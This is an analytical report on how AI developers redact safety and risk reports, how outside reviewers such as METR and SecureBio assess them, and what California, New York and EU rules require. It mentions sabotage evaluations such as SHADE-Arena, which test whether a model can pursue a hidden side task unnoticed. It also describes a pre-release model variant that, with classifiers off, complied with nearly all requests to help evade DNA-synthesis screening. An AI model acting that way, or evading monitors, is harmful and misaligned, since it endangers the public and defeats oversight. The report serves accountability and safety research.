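A company could do well on the first three and still fail its readers on the fourth. For example, it might remove a single sentence, mark the cut and honestly give an excellent reason for it, even though the whole verdict depends on that sentence.

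The cuts in the pilot report were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had got. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it made it, so readers can treat the unmarked passages as complete. METR also accepted both stated reasons for the cuts, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought that publishing the removed text would have done little for transparency or safety.

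METR found two sets of redactions material to its assessment. One removed an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Claude Opus 4, meaning the amount of computation that would give the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The other removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic's argument was mainly about Opus 4 and applied to Opus 4.1 only if the two models were similar enough. METR agreed that they were, partly because of the redacted details, so readers of the public text have to trust METR on that point. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a statement that it had shared this information with METR, so readers can at least see where information is missing.

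METR counted these redactions as material even though the removed evidence supported its agreement with Anthropic. That is broader than METR's own definition, which mentions only disagreements. It is also more useful, because readers need to know about hidden evidence whether it persuaded or worried a reviewer.

Reviewers can also get a developer to improve its report before the public sees it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published review lists 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had dealt with some of the omitted issues in the meantime.

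### Evidence that no black bar covers

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of it in March. In footnotes, Anthropic attributed four of the report's five redactions to "intellectual property protection" and the other to "public safety reasons".

The labels were nearly right. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. The second correction matters because a reader who sees "public safety" may imagine a description of something hazardous, whereas operational security concerns the developer's own defences.

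METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and that the public would have learned little about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR privately asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report, and some of the answers appear nowhere in Anthropic's text. One concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on the test than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated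 scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human check suggested that the unscanned tasks were no more worrying than the rest.

Neither of these facts was behind the report's five redactions, because neither was ever in the text. METR made them public, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them in the report. The four questions apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. For material that was never included, the reviewer's questions to the company reveal more than its verdict on the redactions. METR published the checklist of assumptions it had put to Anthropic for the pilot report, so anyone repeating the exercise can see some of what METR thinks is worth asking, but it could not publish the answers.

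### Agreeing with a verdict and rejecting the argument for it

In May 2026, METR accepted the "very low" verdict in the automated research section of the February risk report but found the published evidence, mainly the small staff survey, inadequate. METR also criticised the argument's structure for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before automating the whole process.

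METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it rejected the company's case for that conclusion and relied on later evidence from outside the report. A company could truthfully summarise this review by mentioning only the agreement, and readers of the summary would not know that METR had rejected the company's case.

Anthropic had supported the section with a private document, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says included an internal review of the report, some results from tracking the speed of research, and the survey questions. METR wrote the updated review in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections and published it alongside the original review. It recommended the original to readers because that version assesses the report as Anthropic first issued it. Publishing both reviews lets the public see how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider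 corrected it. Corrections made before publication, as with the pilot report, leave less of a record.

### November 2026: conclusions without most of the evidence

The assessment METR published on November 5 took much more work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

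Anthropic had redacted its own reports for the earlier reviews, but this time it redacted METR's. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR had secured in advance the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

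Readers can still examine part of the case, such as METR's benchmark-based estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure is lower either because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

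METR's overall judgement was about two, but it was uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful, because the public gets one group's interpretation and cannot try another. Little would be lost if the hidden evidence were a single decisive number that a trustworthy reviewer could read and report on. Brinsa attributes the central judgement to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous even among people who had seen everything.

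Although Anthropic had the power to redact, METR contradicted the company in its companion review of the August risk report on whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR could also describe how the private estimate differed from the public wording. The review describes every redaction that mattered to it. Readers can therefore rely more on METR's independence than on their own ability to check its reasoning.

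### Who can block, who can cut, and who depends on whom

The public learned much less from METR's first evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work on GPT-4 and an early Claude model as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform release decisions. METR asked people not to say it had "audited" either model.

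The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and states that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the analysis. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

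A veto, a redaction and a reviewer's dependence on the developer weaken a review in different ways, as a simple example can show. Suppose that developers issue 100 safety verdicts and 10 are wrong. A reviewer with full access objects to 8 of the 10 wrong verdicts and endorses all the sound ones. The reviewer therefore endorses 92 verdicts, 2 of them wrong, so an endorsed verdict has about a 2% chance of being wrong.

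If the developers have a veto and block all 8 objections, the published endorsements are as reliable as before, but readers cannot tell the 8 blocked reviews from cases where nobody reviewed the verdict. If the reviewer fears losing access and objects to only 4 of the 10 wrong verdicts, it endorses the other 96, of which 6 are wrong. The chance that an endorsed verdict is wrong then rises from about 2% to about 6%. Redacting the reviewer's reasons does not change either error rate, but it makes it much harder for readers to find out whether the reviewer held back objections. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers also object to some sound verdicts.

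A reviewer's right to disclose redactions solves part of this problem with little burden on the developer. For instance, Sato, replying to a reader online on METR's behalf, listed what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of it had affected the conclusions. The list revealed no secrets, and every review could include one.

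METR applied similar terms to four companies together in an exercise that ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about the risks of AI agents used inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide whether its non-public evidence could be published but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement covers a whole document, so it is more useful to a reader than a high-level reason for each redaction.

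METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments and says it is funded by donations, though it does accept free use of developers' models. Access is a harder problem than funding. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with a developer and three done without any company's involvement. Those three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR occasionally tests other companies' models after release without their help, but it needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model or a private report, and the company can refuse next time.

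Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The access Anthropic now offers is hard to reconcile with operational independence, because evaluators who work in its offices and on its computers depend on it for their daily work. Such extensive access may not be possible without some of that dependence.

Employees who talk to reviewers depend on the developer too. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute that account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, while OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking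 out".

### What about the chapters on weapons?

None of the METR reviews described here covers chemical or biological weapons. The pilot report explicitly excluded help for novices making biological weapons, the Opus 4.6 report dealt only with sabotage, and the two later reviews each covered one section, on automated research. METR's finding that the early redactions did little harm therefore does not extend to a chapter on pathogens. More of the redactions in such a chapter would presumably be for public safety, and judging them would take a biologist. SecureBio, which Anthropic named in October 2026 as one of its evaluators, has the right expertise.

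Outsiders with private access can also do more than review redactions. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes analysing the evidence a company already has from generating new facts. METR's reviews of risk reports are mostly analysis. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which produced new facts, is the best recent example of private access in biology.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the model's release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report on November 13. It tested several variants built on the same underlying model: a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards, one that kept its refusal training but had its classifiers switched off, and others with the full safeguards that customers would get.

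SecureBio left refused questions out of its knowledge scores, so the scores measure the model's knowledge rather than how much of it an ordinary user could get.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, original and updated versions | About 61% on both, with classifiers off | GPT-6 Astra about 3 points lower; experts 21.6% on the original version |
| Rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers about them | 77.9% to 106.6% across tasks, railfree | Above the published baseline in some cases |
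| Evading the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA | 69.8%, railfree | GPT-6 Astra 72.8%, railfree |
| Refusing to help with that evasion task, classifiers off | 2.1% of requests at first; 100% after an update | Earlier pre-release models 100% |

The new model also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability. This fits OpenAI's own published results, in which Mowshowitz found small gains and small declines, and the two sets of tests together are better evidence than either alone.

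The refusal result is the one that nobody could have obtained by testing the public product. With its classifiers off, the first variant complied with almost every request to help get a dangerous sequence past DNA screening. Sometimes it replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one and continued, which reduces the immediate danger, but a user could still apply the method to a harmful sequence later. In all the variants with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request. Someone testing the public product would therefore have seen every request refused, with no reason to suspect that one of the two layers of safeguards, the model's own refusals, was barely working.

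The model's own refusals matter because, as SecureBio points out, attackers may find ways past the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio's interim report, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same benchmark. This was a good and quick outcome, but rerunning the same benchmark can't show whether OpenAI fixed the general tendency or only the response to requests of this kind. Dangerous tasks written after the fix would be a better check.

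OpenAI published its system card four days after receiving SecureBio's final report. The card's biology section groups the evidence by the decision it informs, under headings for the High tests, the Critical tests and "additional informational assessments". None of those headings names an outside evaluator, though Turner quotes the passage on Sequitur Research's laboratory simulation. SecureBio groups its evidence by type of test and gives no verdict on either of OpenAI's thresholds. It also describes what it found about the refusal problem, when it reported it and what changed. A system card mainly describes the model that a company releases, and OpenAI had fixed the fault before release. An evaluator's report is a more natural place to record how close a problem came to reaching users, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish their own.

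Short deadlines limit what outside reviewers can test. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and for GPT-5.5 in April it had the models for only eight days. That is enough time for computer tests but not for a laboratory trial with novices, which would show much more directly whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold.

### AEF-1 and audit cards

To judge a review, readers need to know the terms on which it was done, and evaluators have begun to standardise how they report those terms. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent independent assessments, deals more with the relationship between the evaluator and the developer, while STREAM covers whether a developer has described a test properly. Under SecureBio's principles, which build on AEF-1, the evaluator keeps control of its own analysis and discloses what access it had, and the developer may redact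 confidential business information.

In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, and SecureBio decided on the methods. This division is sensible because the developer knows its model best, and an evaluator without such help might underestimate the model. SecureBio's full report also compares the assessment with AEF-1. Because SecureBio made that comparison itself, it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as proof of compliance.

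*Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, makes a related proposal. An audit card would accompany an evaluation and state who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the result. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing reports left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model.

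Most of an audit card for METR's November assessment would be easy to fill in, because METR disclosed its funding, its access and Anthropic's right to redact. The last item would be difficult because other researchers can see from METR's table which evidence is missing, but cannot repeat an analysis of evidence they are not allowed to see. The same item is easier for SecureBio because others can run comparable biology tests on the released model, though not on the early variant that failed to refuse.

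A filled-in card can still describe a weak review. An evaluator might disclose that it had three days, was given no access to a version without safeguards, and signed a contract that let the developer remove anything. The disclosure would at least stop the developer from presenting the result as a thorough examination.

### Should reviewers publish their evidence or only their conclusions?

Anthropic cannot publish everything, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does, which they could not do from published text alone. The SHADE-Arena correction and the 2.1% refusal rate support this argument, since both emerged from questions or tests that depended on private access.

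In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, thinks that reviewers' conclusions are not enough. Cotra is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI, and argues that companies' claims about this risk are still too vague for anyone to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but would not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions.

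Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely can through private channels because sharing is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Readers could then tell the reviewer in the earlier example who catches eight errors in ten from the one who catches four.

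The November redactions came six weeks after Cotra's essay and are close to the situation it warned about. They also show that the first benefit conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for secrecy. Knowing how Anthropic watches for dangerous behaviour can help a competitor make its own models safer. But when the question is how fast research is going, that information overlaps with information about how Anthropic speeds up its research, which can help the competitor move faster. Anthropic accepts that the redactions have a drawback. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote to a British parliamentary committee that they make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

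Financial auditing suggests that a trusted reviewer is enough when agreed rules define what to check. Investors rarely see a company's ledgers, but relying on an auditor's opinion works fairly well because accounting has such rules. Brundage (2026) observes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products or food. AI also has far fewer agreed rules, so an evaluator's opinion depends much more on personal judgement than an auditor's does.

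Reviewers with trusted access can largely settle a precise claim, such as OpenAI's that Astra scored below the thresholds on the Critical biology tests. They could confirm the scores, check how hard the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, and report back without publishing any hazardous biology, so readers would lose little. Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a world-leading specialist depends more on how experts interpret the model's weaknesses. One reviewer would add another judgement, while published ratings and error rates would let many specialists form their own.

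Cotra's essay does not address biology, and its argument needs adjusting there. Publishing everything behind a finding about loss of control mostly reveals how a company works, whereas publishing the transcripts behind a finding about pathogens could help someone make one. But much of what an outside scientist would need, such as the method and the spread of the experts' ratings, is far safer to release. Cotra does not require a report to disclose everything. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as someone at METR.

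When evidence must stay private, reviewers can still publish more than a verdict. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that publicly named reviewers without conflicts of interest say whether the redactions remove key evidence of risk, and whether each redaction is generally reasonable and follows the company's own policy. They could also state whether each important withheld item made them more or less worried. This would seldom reveal a trade secret, and METR's table already identifies the items.

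A second team with the same access would help more. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If both teams read the same confidential evidence separately and estimated that research had doubled in speed, readers would learn that the conclusion did not depend on METR's judgement alone. Estimates as far apart as a 1.3-fold and a 3-fold speedup would show readers that the evidence left the answer very uncertain. Anthropic would not have to publish any of the evidence in either case.

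## What do laws require developers to publish, and what may they redact?

METR read Anthropic's private evidence in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic agreed to it, on terms the two negotiated. A law can impose terms that a developer cannot refuse. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. The European Union uses its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

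### What California requires with a new model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. None of these items concerns danger, so a smaller company with a very capable model can comply without mentioning biological weapons.

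A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. It must also publish the framework, including how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

California requires only "summaries" of a developer's assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. A developer could arguably satisfy this with three sentences: "We assessed whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It did not reach our threshold. An outside group ran some of the tests." These contain no score, number of attempts or value for the threshold, and would get almost no credit under STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. California encourages developers to match or exceed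 the industry's best practices but explicitly does not require it.

This is odd, because the legislature itself found in SB 53 that developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law could have required a score and a threshold for whichever tests the developer relied on. Because that requirement would not name particular tests, it would avoid one objection used to defend the looser wording, which is that a list of tests in a statute would soon be out of date, as tests saturate within months.

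The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But for hacking, the definition includes only attacks that the model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal group used a model to find flaws but directed the attack itself, the risk would seem to fall outside the definition. Companies test for and report on that kind of help, but they could probably stop without breaking this part of the law.

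A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

### Redacting a sentence and never writing it

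SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes when "necessary" to comply with another law or to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53's redaction rules go further in one respect than Anthropic's own rules, which cover risk reports but not system cards. A developer can meet the law's publication duty with a system card, and the redaction rules then apply to that card.

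The California list is also slightly narrower than Anthropic's, with no general exception for intellectual property or personal privacy, although a privacy statute could justify a redaction. In a document covered by SB 53, Anthropic would have had to show that a commercially sensitive passage, like the one METR found to contain no intellectual property, was a trade secret. That may not be difficult, since California defines trade secrets broadly, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to weigh the secret against the public's interest in reading it, which Anthropic said it had done in its 2025 pilot report.

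The larger weakness is that SB 53's redaction rules apply only to text that a developer has removed from a document. If a company writes "the model scored 91%" and blacks out the number, it must explain the redaction and keep the figure. If it writes only "the model was below our threshold", it has summarised its result, as the law requires, without redacting anything. It doesn't have to explain the missing score, and this section of the law doesn't require it to keep the score, even though readers are less likely to notice an unmarked omission than a marked redaction.

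Nobody outside the company has an automatic right to see the unredacted version. The developer decides what to cut, and no official approves the cuts in advance. California's Attorney General enforces the law and could challenge a redaction in court, but would first need some reason to suspect it. Martinez, in a comment for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that the right to redact covers only published documents, not what a developer sends to the state. Martinez is concerned for developers, who may have signed confidentiality agreements with the outside firms that help them build and test models. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary and chooses what goes into it, which makes this limit on redaction less useful to the state.

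An employee is the person most likely to alert the Attorney General. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not prevent or punish disclosures by these employees if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. An employee who knew that a redacted passage contradicted the visible text could report it under this provision.

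### When is a reassuring report illegal?

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This could cover a summary that is literally true but leaves out the most important result. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

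Anthropic's filter gap shows how much the exception could matter. When Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February 2026, it had not considered the contractor platforms where its biological filters were off, which suggests that it gave the rating in good faith. Whether the oversight was reasonable is harder to judge, and a court would have to decide. The section does not expressly require developers to correct statements they later find to be wrong, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had to say anything between closing the gap in April and disclosing it in August.

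California's duty to report incidents probably would not have applied to a safeguard that failed for 11 months without any known misuse. A "critical safety incident" requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and such a failure meets neither condition. Developers must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but the report is exempt from public-records requests.

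The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. If the Attorney General found that a company had misled the public, the company might lose more money from departing customers than from the fine. Anthropic's shares have also traded on the Nasdaq since November, so investors can now sue it under American securities law over misleading statements.

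### New York and Illinois

New York originally went further than California on redactions. Its RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, required large developers to keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years and to give the state's homeland security division and Attorney General access to unredacted versions, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required an annual audit by an independent third party. The developer would publish a summary, "with appropriate redactions", and send it to the division.

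New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature amend it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final amendment to March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

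In its final form, the Act requires much the same documents as SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model, and large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The amendment was meant to align the two laws, so California's wording is a better guide to New York's current requirements than the December text. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' safety reports, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California* notes that the office and the Attorney General will share enforcement. A standing office could learn to recognise a summary with too little detail, and is more likely to do so than an Attorney General who looks at AI only when someone complains.

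Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. How much this helps readers of a redacted report depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without considering whether the published summary fairly represents the results. The most useful thing an auditor could tell readers is whether anything the company withheld would change their view of its conclusion. If the public sees only a redacted summary of the audit, as under New York's original plan, the auditor would need a right like METR's to disclose that the redactions mattered.

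### The European Union: a full report for the regulator

The EU separates what the regulator sees from what the public sees. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign.

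Under that chapter, a company sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The model report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and describes its evaluations and their results. It also includes at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which keeps the company from picking only reassuring ones.

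The public gets much less. A signatory publishes a summarised version of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than California's "trade secrets". Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require the company to describe and justify each removal, so a European reader may not be able to tell where it has cut something.

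| Law or code | Who sees more than the public | Who judges whether a redaction is proper | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No one automatically; the developer keeps redacted information for five years | The developer, unless the Attorney General challenges it in court | $1 million, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | In the December 2025 text, the homeland security division and the Attorney General; since the amendment, a financial services office receives safety reports | The developer at first; the new office and the Attorney General enforce the Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
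| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | The developer at first; the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |

Only the European fine grows with the company. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it starts to rise above a turnover of €500 million and reaches €1.5 billion at €50 billion. But the fine is mainly for companies that break the Act or mislead the regulator, and a company that publishes a vague summary does neither if the AI Office has the full report.

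Laws in California, New York and the EU do not require developers to publish scores or numerical thresholds. OpenAI therefore published more than it had to when it gave eight biology scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with its mark, and it could leave them out of a future card.

### The missing Gemini report

None of these rules was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025. Critics could rely only on Google's pledge, made at an international summit in 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had helped test them. Google published a six-page card three weeks after making the model available, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

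That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google DeepMind to publish a timetable for its safety reports, to name the agencies and third parties that test each model, and to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. The last request matters because Google had called the early release a "preview", which left room to argue that the real launch, and the report due with it, was still to come.

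SB 53 would now make that argument much harder. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still claim that a preview was an evaluation, but the claim would not be very convincing if it was also advertising the model to customers as its best. The parliamentarians could not cite a definition like this or threaten a penalty.

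### A parliamentary committee asks for METR's report

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tested its own influence. It was already holding an inquiry into AI safety. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on October 13 and putting their evidence to representatives of four AI companies the same day.

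On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, about METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne asked for either the full text or some other access to the redacted material, along with the basis for each redaction. The redacted material included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analysis of what might slow development, and projections of future models' results. Byrne set a deadline of December 4.

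Anthropic replied by the deadline but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that the redacted information was confidential and "highly commercially sensitive", and that it could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions, although Byrne had asked about each, and did not use the term "trade secrets". White described the loss of outside verification as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

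Byrne replied to White the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is good, because the harm White describes would occur only if competitors learned the information. Anthropic already lets METR's staff read it, and shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Anthropic could object that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak, or that other countries' legislatures would make the same request, but White raises neither point in the letter.

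SB 53 and its redaction rules would not have settled the dispute, because they apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, and METR published this report under a private agreement. The European AI Office has more power than the committee, because it can demand information from a company when checking compliance with the AI Act and fine the company for refusing.

Byrne's second letter is a request and invokes no power to compel. Commons committees have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", but enforcement is weak. A committee can report a refusal to the whole House, which can declare it a contempt. However, the House has not fined anyone since 1666 and in recent times has done little more than admonish people. The power works best when both the person and the papers are in Britain. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents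 from Ted Kramer, an American software executive who was suing Facebook and had brought them on a visit to London. But that committee could not make Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, come and answer questions. Byrne's committee could summon Anthropic's staff in Britain, but that would not necessarily give it access to files held in California.

If Anthropic provided a confidential copy, the committee would need technical help to decide whether the redactions changed the report's meaning. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise, but British testers also seem to depend on companies' consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.
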